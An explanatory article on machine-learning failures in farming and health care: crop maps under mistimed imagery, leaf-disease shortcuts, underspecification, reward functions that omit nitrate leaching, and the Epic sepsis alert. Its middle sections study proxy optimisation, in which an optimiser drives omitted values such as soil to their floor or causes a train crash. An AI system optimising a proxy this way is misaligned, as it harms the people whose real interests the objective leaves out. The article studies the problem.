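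Accuracy fell at every site. Most of the loss was in crops, while classes that look distinctive on a single date, such as open water, lost relatively little. This fits the explanation that badly timed images remove the seasonal pattern the model uses to tell crops apart.

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the gap between continents comes from image timing. The eight pairs show that bad timing can cause a fall of that size, but not how often it did at the European sites. Even with well-timed images, the two European sites in this test scored 0.43 and 0.56, below the American average. Some of the gap also comes from class definitions that differ between countries. When the researchers merged the 13 classes into 10, accuracy rose by 4 points in Europe and by 19 in Canada, although merging classes can never lower this kind of score.

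### Confidence that stays high when accuracy falls

The model gives every class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. If it is well calibrated, it is right on about 80% of the pixels where its confidence is 80%. To measure the mismatch, Kolluru and colleagues sorted the *n* pixels into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of pixels *n_b*:

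$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

At Kearney, this error was 0.004 in season and 0.401 off season, when the model was right on 36% of the land but had an average confidence of 76%. The share of the map it labelled "other", its catch-all class, grew from under 1% to 39%. Essentially none of those labels were correct, though the model's average confidence in them was 77%.

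Across the eight off-season maps, 12% to 51% of the land was mislabelled with a confidence of at least 50%. The lowest share was at Thizy, where accuracy had barely fallen, so many of those errors were probably there in season too. Kearney and Urbana both had the highest share, and the confidence scores would have given a farm adviser little reason to distrust much of either map.

The slower check that detected the shift is a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and reruns the same image, here 20 times. The average of the 20 results gives a probability for each class, and the entropy *H* measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

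$$\bar p_c=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}p_{c,t}\qquad\qquad H=-\sum_{c=1}^{13}\bar p_c\ln \bar p_c$$

*H* ranges from zero, when all the probability is on one class, to about 2.56, when it is spread evenly over all 13. The thinned-out networks should agree on a familiar image because they were all trained to handle it. They may disagree on an unfamiliar one, which spreads the average probability over more classes and raises *H*.

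Entropy rose in all eight pairs, even at Thizy, where the calibration error hardly changed. This is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears, because mean confidence also fell in all eight. The researchers judged confidence by whether it kept pace with accuracy, but they judged entropy only by whether it rose.

It would also be hard to use these entropy values as a warning. A user who has only the badly timed images can't see that entropy has risen, so they would need a fixed level above which to distrust a map. No such level works here, because the off-season map of Kearney, with 36% accuracy, had lower entropy than the in-season maps of six other sites.

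The released model has dropout only in its final part, so Kolluru and colleagues describe their values as a lower bound on its uncertainty. Each of the 20 runs gave the same label as a run without dropout on at least 98% of pixels. Much of the rise in entropy may therefore have come from probabilities that were already more spread out without dropout, which a user could measure in an ordinary run. A model with dropout throughout might give a clearer warning.

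### Shortcuts in photographs of diseased leaves

A mistimed satellite image lacks information that the model needs. A model can also fail because its training data contain shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in those data but not reliably elsewhere. Shortcuts in photographs of diseased leaves have been well studied.

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained networks on PlantVillage, a collection of 54,306 photographs of single leaves on plain backgrounds. The networks had to classify each photograph as one of 38 combinations of crop and disease, including healthy leaves. The best network correctly classified 99.35% of held-out photographs. On 121 photographs that the researchers found online, mostly through an image search, accuracy was 31.4%. Random guessing would score 2.6%.

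They expected that more varied photographs would be enough to close much of this gap. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) offered another explanation, that classifiers may be relying on the backgrounds of the photographs. Noyan reduced each photograph to eight background pixels, from the corners and the midpoints of the sides, and trained a simple classifier on those alone. The pixels show no part of the disease, yet the classifier was right on 49.0% of held-out photographs. The same procedure on a standard set of handwritten digits scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

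The likely cause is the way people took the photographs. They laid the leaves on grey or black backgrounds outdoors, in sun or cloud. If someone photographs all the leaves with one disease in a single session, those pictures share a background colour and lighting, and a network can score well by recognising the session instead of the disease. Randomly splitting the photographs into training and test sets doesn't expose this, because both sets contain pictures from the same sessions.

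Removing the background may not solve the problem, since the light also falls on the leaf. The network that scored 31.4% online had trained on leaves with the background cut away. Noyan also tested this idea by predicting the disease from a single number, the blurriness of the picture. Blur in the leaf alone gave 10.0% accuracy, and blur in the whole picture gave 11.7%. This is weak evidence, however, because always answering with one particular disease class would also score about 10%. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) counts 5,507 orange-tree leaves in PlantVillage, about a tenth of the collection, all with the same disease.

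Noyan's eight-pixel test shows that a shortcut is available, but doesn't show whether a particular network uses it. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tested one network for this on a 15-class subset of PlantVillage. They trained it on a mixture of original photographs, leaves on black backgrounds and leaves on random backgrounds. It scored 98.97% on the original photographs, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. Always guessing the largest class would score about 16%, so the network got little information from the background. The study gives no background-only score for the network before this mixed training, so it's unclear how much the training helped. The researchers also didn't test the network on photographs taken in a field.

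### Three kinds of model on laboratory and field photographs

AgriPath allows a much larger test of the move from laboratory to field images. Mooraj and colleagues combined public collections into a dataset of 111,307 images covering 65 combinations of crop and disease, with each image labelled as laboratory or field. They trained and tested models on a more balanced subset of 28,482 images.

They compared three families of model. Convolutional networks, the kind that Mohanty and colleagues used, build up their answer from small patches of the picture. Contrastive models have already learned to match pictures with captions, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top. Generative models write their answer as text. The models were scored by macro-F1. For each disease, this combines the share of its images that the model identified with the share of the model's diagnoses of that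 disease that were correct, and the results are then averaged over the diseases. The score runs from 0 to 100, and random guessing gets about 2.

| Model family | Lab-trained, lab pictures | Lab-trained, field pictures | Field-trained, lab pictures | Trained on both, field pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 96.7–97.5 | **4.3–6.3** | 12.8–13.4 | 69.9–74.6 |
| Contrastive | 94.9–95.8 | **11.0–13.5** | 17.4–19.8 | 72.9–74.5 |
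| Generative | 88.8–94.5 | **18.3–24.6** | 10.6–20.7 | 68.7–78.4 |

The family of models that did best in the laboratory did worst in the field, so a buyer who relied on laboratory scores would have chosen the wrong one. The generative models held up best, but even they were of little use to a farmer when trained only on laboratory pictures. Their advantage may have little to do with their ability to generate text, since they also differ from the convolutional networks in size and in the pictures used in their earlier training.

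Part of the collapse comes from differences in which diseases the laboratory and field collections cover. One of the field collections in AgriPath has ten categories of rice leaf, while the only laboratory collection with rice has four. A model trained in the laboratory had therefore probably never seen some of the diseases it had to name, and being more robust to lighting would not have helped it name them. Clutter and poor light in field pictures also can't explain all of the collapse, because the field-trained models failed on clean laboratory pictures too.

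Training on both laboratory and field pictures raised the field scores to around 70 or more, which supports Mohanty and colleagues' view that more varied data help. Noyan warns that careless additions can create a new shortcut. If some diseases appear only in field pictures and others only in laboratory ones, a model can rule out half the answers by recognising the setting. AgriPath's balancing reduces this problem, but some diseases still come almost entirely from one setting.

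Generative models also fail in a distinct way, by giving answers that the software cannot match to a valid label. About 40% of these answers were blank, and others named crops or diseases that were not among the options, such as "icicle apple". For a farmer, a blank is less dangerous than a plausible wrong answer. One contrastive model assigned 42% to early blight and 45% to late blight on a potato leaf, and the two diseases need different treatments.

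### Equal test scores, different behaviour after a shift

If a shortcut improves the training score, any sufficiently well-trained model can be expected to use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of them may rely on the shape of a lesion and another on its colour. If both work equally well in the training data, nothing in training or testing favours the one that will go on working elsewhere. In the notation used for the harvest forecasts, two models *f*₁ and *f*₂ have nearly the same average loss in training conditions but different losses in use:

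$$R_P(f_1)\approx R_P(f_2)\qquad\text{but}\qquad R_Q(f_1)\neq R_Q(f_2)$$

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights. On the standard test, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Average accuracy ordinarily falls when the test images change in this way, but the wider spread is a sign of underspecification. A model's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

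The effect was smaller on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Artificial damage such as pixelation may therefore exaggerate how much models would differ after a more natural change.

In an example closer to real use, the researchers fine-tuned a model ten times to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random seed. The models' accuracy varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had almost identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. So calibration measured on familiar equipment may not carry over to new equipment either.

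Something similar may explain why Gui and colleagues' three maize runs scored so differently once the soil readings were gone. There is no comparable evidence for crop maps, because Kolluru and colleagues tested only one released version of Prithvi 2.0. A second version trained in the same way might have done better or worse in Europe. A company that retrains its weed detector every winter would need to test each new version in unfamiliar fields, even if the score on the old test pictures hasn't changed.

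## Maximising crop yield while soil and water go uncounted

A farm system can recognise every plant and forecast every harvest correctly but still do damage if its objective leaves out soil or downstream water. Earlier farm technologies aimed at yield contributed to new pest problems, loss of biodiversity and pollution, and AI tuned for yield may do the same over larger areas. In one scenario, a program that recommends whatever raises the harvest gradually wears out the soil. In another, a few programs manage huge areas planted with a single crop, and one model error or badly calibrated sensor leads to over-fertilising, damaged soil life and crop failure on a large scale.

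Researchers want designers to guard against these scenarios, which aren't based on any recorded case of a machine-learning system ruining a farm's soil. The closest evidence comes from crop simulators, which calculate both grain yield and how much nitrogen washes out of a field. There is also some mathematical work on when leaving something out of an objective must cause harm.

### What the reward counts

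Nitrate leaching is the damage these simulations track most often. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (2022) explains that it happens when heavy rain washes nitrate below the roots. The farmer loses the fertiliser, and the nitrate over-enriches rivers and streams. That study subtracts penalties from its reward for leaching and for applying more than a set total of nitrogen.

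Designers disagree about whether to include such a term. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) penalises its maize policies for leaching. *NDRL* (2025), which irrigates and fertilises cotton, rewards yield and subtracts penalties based on stress. *To Measure or Not* (2025) rewards wheat yield but limits how much nitrogen the policy can apply, which partly protects the water without measuring it. Gui and colleagues' profit formula leaves leaching out.

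*Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most complete objectives. The earlier system it builds on, Agri-SAGE, maximised only grain yield. The new system gives maize farmers weekly advice and maximises revenue minus production costs and a "sustainability penalty", which puts a price on each unit of waterlogging, surplus nitrogen, water draining below the roots, leached nitrogen and carbon lost from the soil.

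Even so, the optimiser searches only within a sensible range that a language model proposes for each dose. This is partly because it might otherwise choose enormous nitrogen applications that raise the simulated yield but would make no sense on a farm.

### Nitrate losses with and without a penalty

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, trained policies on the same simulated field with different rewards. The field grew maize in Florida in the weather of 1982, and the simulator was DSSAT. On each day *t* the policy chose how much nitrogen *N* and water *W* to apply, and the simulator calculated the nitrate leached, *L*. The season's reward, with *Y* as the harvest, was:

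$$w_1Y-\sum_t\left(w_2N_t+w_3W_t+w_4L_t\right)$$

Setting *w*₄ to zero leaves leaching out, and setting *w*₂ to zero makes fertiliser free. These are the results, in kilograms per hectare:

| Policy | Nitrogen applied | Nitrate leached | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida production guide | 360 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Trained on profit | 200 | **36** | 10,852 |
| Trained on profit, nitrogen at double price | 160 | 35 | 10,358 |
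| Trained on profit, free water | 200 | 59 | 11,244 |
| Trained with leaching penalised | 200 | **39** | 10,926 |
| Trained on profit, free nitrogen | 19,920 | **6,205** | 10,865 |

The policy trained on profit leached about a sixth as much nitrate as the official guide, although its reward ignored leaching. It also leached slightly less than the policy trained to avoid leaching, and scored higher on that policy's reward, at 1,673 against 1,651. Tao and colleagues evaluated only one trained policy for each reward, so a difference of 3 kg means little. But leaving leaching out of the reward evidently did no harm on this field. Nitrogen costs money, and nitrogen that washes away does not feed the crop, so a policy that avoids waste also pollutes less. On a second simulated field, in Zaragoza, Spain, the profit-trained policy leached almost nothing, compared with about 4 kg under local farmers'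 usual practice.

The last row of the table shows what happened when fertiliser was free and leaching uncounted. The policy applied about a hundred times as much nitrogen as the profit-trained one and gained 13 kg of grain, because its reward had no penalty for adding more. Under the leaching penalty Tao and colleagues used elsewhere, each kilogram of leached nitrate cancels the value of 25 kg of maize. With that penalty added and fertiliser still free, this field scores about −29,000. The profit-trained field scores 1,673 on the same reward with its fertiliser paid for. No farmer would spread 20 tonnes of nitrogen on a hectare, but a fertiliser subsidy also weakens the limit that price puts on fertiliser use.

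Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability*, retrained a fertilising policy for maize in Iowa with the weight on nitrate leaching set anywhere from zero to 50 times the weight on fertiliser. The policy used the same total amount of nitrogen at every setting. With higher leaching weights, it avoided fertilising on rainy days where it could, and less nitrate leached. They give no figures for that comparison, but the amounts were probably tiny. With the leaching weight at five times the fertiliser weight, leaching was 0.12 kg per hectare in 1999, which took about 23 cents off a total reward of roughly 584 dollars.

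A larger study by Mandrini, Pittelkow and colleagues, *Exploring Trade-Offs Between Profit, Yield, and the Environmental Footprint* (2022), found a clearer benefit from counting leaching. The researchers used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to recommend a nitrogen rate for each maize field based on its soil, early weather and young crop. They trained it on simulations of 240 Illinois fields, run in a program called APSIM, with nitrogen rates from 0 to 320 kg per hectare. They then applied its recommendations to 4,030 other fields, in years left out of the training data.

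One version learned the most profitable rate at current prices, and another learned it for a farmer who pays a fee of 13.20 dollars for each kilogram of nitrogen leached above a regional threshold. The researchers report this fee because it reduces leaching by about a fifth.

| Average per hectare | Trained on profit | Trained on profit minus leaching fee |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen applied | 176 kg | 144 kg |
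| Nitrogen leached | 38.8 kg | 31.4 kg |
| Yield | 12.6 tonnes | 12.2 tonnes |
| Farm profit after any fee | $1,849 | $1,682 |

Most of the fall in profit is the fee, which the government could hand back. The real cost of the change is about 30 dollars per hectare. Mandrini and colleagues value the damage from nitrate in groundwater at 16.10 dollars per kilogram of nitrogen, so leaching 7.4 kg less per hectare is worth about 119 dollars. On those figures, the recommender trained on profit alone gives up roughly 89 dollars of value per hectare. Without figures for an unfertilised field, one can't say whether its recommendations are worse than applying no fertiliser.

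The penalty mattered in Illinois because the last 32 kg of nitrogen in the most profitable dose added 7.4 kg of leaching along with 0.4 tonnes of maize. On the Florida field, cutting the dose from 200 to 160 kg reduced the maize yield by half a tonne and prevented only about 1 kg of leaching, so there was little for a penalty to improve.

The studies' leaching estimates also differ widely. The Illinois average is more than 300 times the Iowa figure, although both describe maize in the American Midwest. Part of the difference arises because Mandrini and colleagues included the following soybean year and 30 years of varied weather. But they also used a different simulator, and Wang and colleagues caution that DSSAT may underestimate leaching in very dry conditions. A designer who adds a leaching penalty to the reward has to rely on the simulator's estimate, so if that estimate is far too low,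 the penalty will be too.

### Why an optimiser would use up whatever its objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, such as yield, soil condition and water quality. People value all of them, so true value rises with each. A cost function *C* represents limited resources. It also rises with every attribute, and only states with *C(s)* ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

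The optimiser receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. It changes the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy includes yield but not soil, and in the final state the soil is still slightly above its lowest possible level.

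1. Let the soil get very slightly worse. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't count soil.
2. The cost falls, because cost rises with every attribute. Some resources are now spare.
3. Spend them on a little more yield. Cost changes smoothly, so a small enough increase is always affordable.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was in the supposed final state, so that state was not the proxy's maximum.

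The same argument applies to any omitted attribute that can still be reduced. It doesn't depend on how the optimiser works or how much people care about the soil.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier made the point informally in a discussion on the website Edge, which *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) quotes. Russell said that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. The theorem strengthens "often" to "always", but only under strong assumptions.

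One referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper wrote that its result depended heavily on the assumptions about everything strictly increasing. The Florida simulations support this. In the model, giving up some clean water always frees resources for more yield, but in the simulation, polluting the water mostly meant wasting fertiliser, so the profit-trained policy had nothing to gain from it. Russell's looser wording better describes the policy with free nitrogen, which pushed leaching to an extreme for almost no gain.

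Another referee objected that designers build real systems for limited tasks and test them on those tasks. A program that only recommends a nitrogen rate can't turn every unit of soil into grain, because it doesn't control enough of the farm. The theorem applies most directly to an optimiser that can trade every attribute against every other, and the crop programs in these studies are far from able to do this.

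### A worked example with yield and soil

Neth gives a small example in which the two attributes are happiness and beauty. Here they are yield, *x*, and soil condition, *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is:

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

Under the limit, each further unit of either attribute takes twice as many resources as the one before. Total value is highest when the resources are split evenly, with *x* and *y* both about 3.32 and a total of about 6.64.

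If the optimiser maximises *x* alone, it ends with the soil at zero. At that point 2ˣ can be at most 19, so *x* is about 4.25. Total value is also about 4.25, because the soil adds nothing.

Suppose the farm starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6. The sum 2³ + 2³ is only 16, so there are some spare resources, and the optimiser can use these to raise yield before it touches the soil. After that it has to trade one for the other:

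| Soil condition | Highest affordable yield | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | **6.58** |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | **4.25** |

Yield rises at every step, but true value rises from 6 to 6.58 and then falls well below 6. This is overoptimisation, in which the optimiser pushes a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. The final step gives up one unit of soil for 0.08 of yield. Someone who tracked only the harvest would see steady but slowing progress even as true value fell.

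If the farm starts at (2, 2) instead, its value is 4. The optimiser can raise yield to 4 without harming the soil, which brings the value to 6. It then runs the soil down and finishes at 4.25 as before. Overoptimisation has lowered this farm's value from its peak too, but the farm still ends slightly above its starting point because the soil started lower and reached zero before its decline cancelled the gain in yield.

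### When the damage exceeds the benefit

The theorem establishes where the omitted attributes end up, but not whether people are worse off as a result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell addressed that question using a condition called Compactness. It holds if, for any chosen level of true value, however low, the set of states that are at least that good and satisfy the cost limit is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that either exceeds the cost limit or is worse than the chosen level. They proved that, given Compactness, optimising any incomplete proxy can reduce true value below any level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

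Neth objects that the theorem depends too heavily on the proviso about the floor. The yield-and-soil example satisfies Compactness, but the farm that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. The theorem implies a loss if the soil could get bad enough, but it doesn't establish whether the soil can get that bad.

Neth also objects that Compactness excludes perfectly reasonable ideas of value. If there is any limit to how bad things can get, then every affordable state is at least that good. That set has no boundary on the low side, because the condition ignores the floors and one can always make a state cheaper by lowering its attributes. Compactness therefore fails. But a limit of this sort does not make the proxy safe. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that ranks the states in the same order and squeezes their values between 0 and 1:

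$$\sigma(x+y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

Compactness no longer holds, but the even state is still the best, and optimising the proxy still drives the soil to zero.

Neth proposes two replacements. **Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state where true value is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. In the farm example, this means the best feasible farm has some soil quality left. Optimising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor, so the final state cannot be the best one. This proves that people end up worse off than in the best feasible state, but not that they end up worse off than today. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance.

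**Actual Balance** holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor in the starting state *s*₀ and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than *s*₀. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. In the example, the best feasible state with the soil at zero is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the farm that starts at 6 but not for the one that starts at 4.

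The two conditions correspond to two ways of measuring the loss. With *u* for true value and *s** for the state that maximises the proxy:

$$\text{ideal loss}=\max_{s}u(s)-u(s^*)\qquad\qquad\text{actual loss}=u(s_0)-u(s^*)$$

The ideal loss is about 2.4 for both farms. The actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, starting from (2, 2). The actual loss, rather than the ideal loss, measures whether the optimiser destroyed value, as long as the farm would otherwise have stayed the same.

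Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem already establishes that the soil ends at its floor, and the condition adds only that a farm with ruined soil is worse than the present one, which is a claim about farms that no theorem can settle. The claim is easier to believe for soil than for the look of the hedgerows. But soil also affects later harvests, so an objective that counted yield over several decades would include part of the soil's value without naming it. The omission is most serious for a program that counts one season at a time, as Gui and colleagues' programs did.

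Neth stresses that all of this concerns the long run, because the theorem describes only the state on which the process finally settles. It assumes nothing about the path to that state, so it can't be used to predict how quickly the soil declines or when true value starts to fall. An optimiser might improve a farm for 50 years before damaging it, or damage it on the first day. Predicting the timing would require knowing how a particular system searches and how fast it changes the world.

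*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper is an argument about general-purpose AI and has no experiment. It also points out that training never fully achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and computing time runs out. The paper treats this as a further source of error, since the system ends up doing something different from what its designers specified. Incomplete training also means that no real system reaches the final state the theorem describes. In the example, an optimiser that stopped at a soil condition of 3 would have succeeded, which is why stopping early is one of the proposed remedies.

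### A bad objective can pass an accuracy check

A designer might respond by comparing the proxy with people's real preferences before using it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine how much protection this check gives. In their simplest model, people give each of a finite number of possible states a value between 0 and 1. The system also assigns each state a value, and it passes the check if its values differ from people's on at most a fraction β of the states. An optimiser then keeps raising the probability of the states the system values most.

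Cross and colleagues call the system's values *catastrophic* if enough optimisation always lowers people's expected value to that of the worst state. They prove that, if people don't rate all states equally and rate none as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the check exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states. The check therefore rules out catastrophic values only if it allows no disagreement.

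The proof uses a single wrong entry. It assigns a value of 1 to the state that people like least and leaves everything else unchanged. The system then ranks that state above all others, and a strong optimiser will bring it about.

In one example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Value to people | Value to the system |
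|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns (crash) | 0.0 | **1.0** |

The system is right about three states out of four, but it will still cause the crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are more than a million, so a system could match people's judgements on about 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst one.

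If people rate some states as perfect, the check can allow slightly more error, because a catastrophic system must then undervalue all of those states as well as overvalue a terrible one. But no such check is strict enough in a continuous world, where value changes smoothly from one state to the next. However small the permitted disagreement, someone can construct values that match people's almost everywhere but have a very thin spike at the worst point.

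**These theorems show that catastrophic values can exist, not that they are likely.** Cross and colleagues describe the values with the spike as "not particularly natural", and expect the most natural values that pass a strict check to be well aligned with people's. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of values, which the model doesn't cover. The check is also crude because it counts every state equally, whereas a careful engineer testing a railway controller would begin with the crashes. Testing the worst state directly would rule out the fully catastrophic case, though Cross and colleagues show that values leading to almost equally bad states could still pass.

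Another of their results applies directly to adding soil and water to farm objectives. They consider a system whose objective includes everything people care about and always rises with more of each attribute, but trades the attributes off at the wrong rate. Such a system never wastes resources, because it always ends at a state where improving one attribute means giving up some of another. But it can end at any of those states, including the one people like least. In their example, a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

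The same thing can happen on the farm with the limit of 20. If the objective is 20*x* + *y*, which gives soil a twentieth of the weight of yield, the optimiser still drives the soil to zero. It does so for any weight on yield above 19, because when the soil is almost gone, giving up one unit of yield saves only about 19 units of soil. Wang and colleagues took their main leaching weight, five times the weight on fertiliser, from an earlier study. If a weight like that is far too low for the real damage, including leaching in the objective may change very little.

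### A deployed case: predicting cost in place of illness

The best-documented harm from an omitted variable in a deployed system comes from American health care. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software that scores patients and selects those with the highest scores. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients and used the software's prediction of each patient's care costs as a proxy for illness.

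Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients at this hospital cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. The software predicted those lower costs and so gave Black patients lower scores. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

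The harm occurred without a distribution shift. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups among the patients for whom the hospital used it, so neither a held-out test scored on cost nor more data of the same kind would have exposed the problem. Ranking patients once by the wrong quantity was enough to cause the harm, without extreme optimisation.

The case also differs from the yield-and-soil example because yield is one part of what people value, whereas patients don't want high medical bills at all. Neth calls a stand-in like the medical bill a correlated proxy, because people use it when they believe it moves with what they care about. Here the correlation held for patients in general but was weaker for those who had trouble getting care.

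The software clearly harmed the sicker patients who would have had a place under a better ranking, one based on illness. Compared with having no programme, they may have lost nothing, and the patients who got in presumably gained. Whether the software did worse than the no-action baseline depends on how the hospital would otherwise have filled the places.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product, and told it to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring federally funded health providers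 to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault only because they had the patients' medical records as well as their bills, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were, which the objective had left out.

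## A sepsis alert used in hospitals unlike those it was built on

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Like the software that ranked patients by predicted cost, the model was trained on hospital bills. When researchers tested it at one large hospital, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised false alarms about thousands of others.

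Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. An accurate early warning could save many lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise early because its common signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in other conditions.

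### What the model predicts, and from what

Epic Systems, whose software many hospitals use to keep patient records, released the model in 2018. The company developed and checked it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. The model multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, which is the same in every hospital, then adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The items include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures.

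The model was trained to predict a proxy for the onset of sepsis. Tech Brew (2021), citing the medical news site Stat, reported that the model learned to flag when doctors would bill for treating sepsis, which isn't always when a patient first shows signs of it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, said it was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

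Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score *S* than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{sepsis}}>S_{\text{no sepsis}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{sepsis}}=S_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the risk score at which a hospital sends an alert, and it doesn't show how many alerts will be false.

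### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test of the model, covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's own documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all stays.

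Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher threshold.

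But the threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

A better defence is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria from US health agencies. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of those researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

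The score can vary considerably with the definition of sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues tested a newer version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits, its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's range therefore doesn't measure distribution shift alone.

Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients seem to make up 7% of all stays with sepsis, although Jercich reports the 7% as a share of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. The model flagged about 840 stays with sepsis, so in nearly four fifths of them staff had apparently recognised the sepsis in time without it.

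### Why rarer sepsis means more false alarms

An alert can become less useful in a new hospital even if the model ranks patients just as well there. Three quantities determine the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of patients with sepsis that the model flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of all patients who have sepsis.

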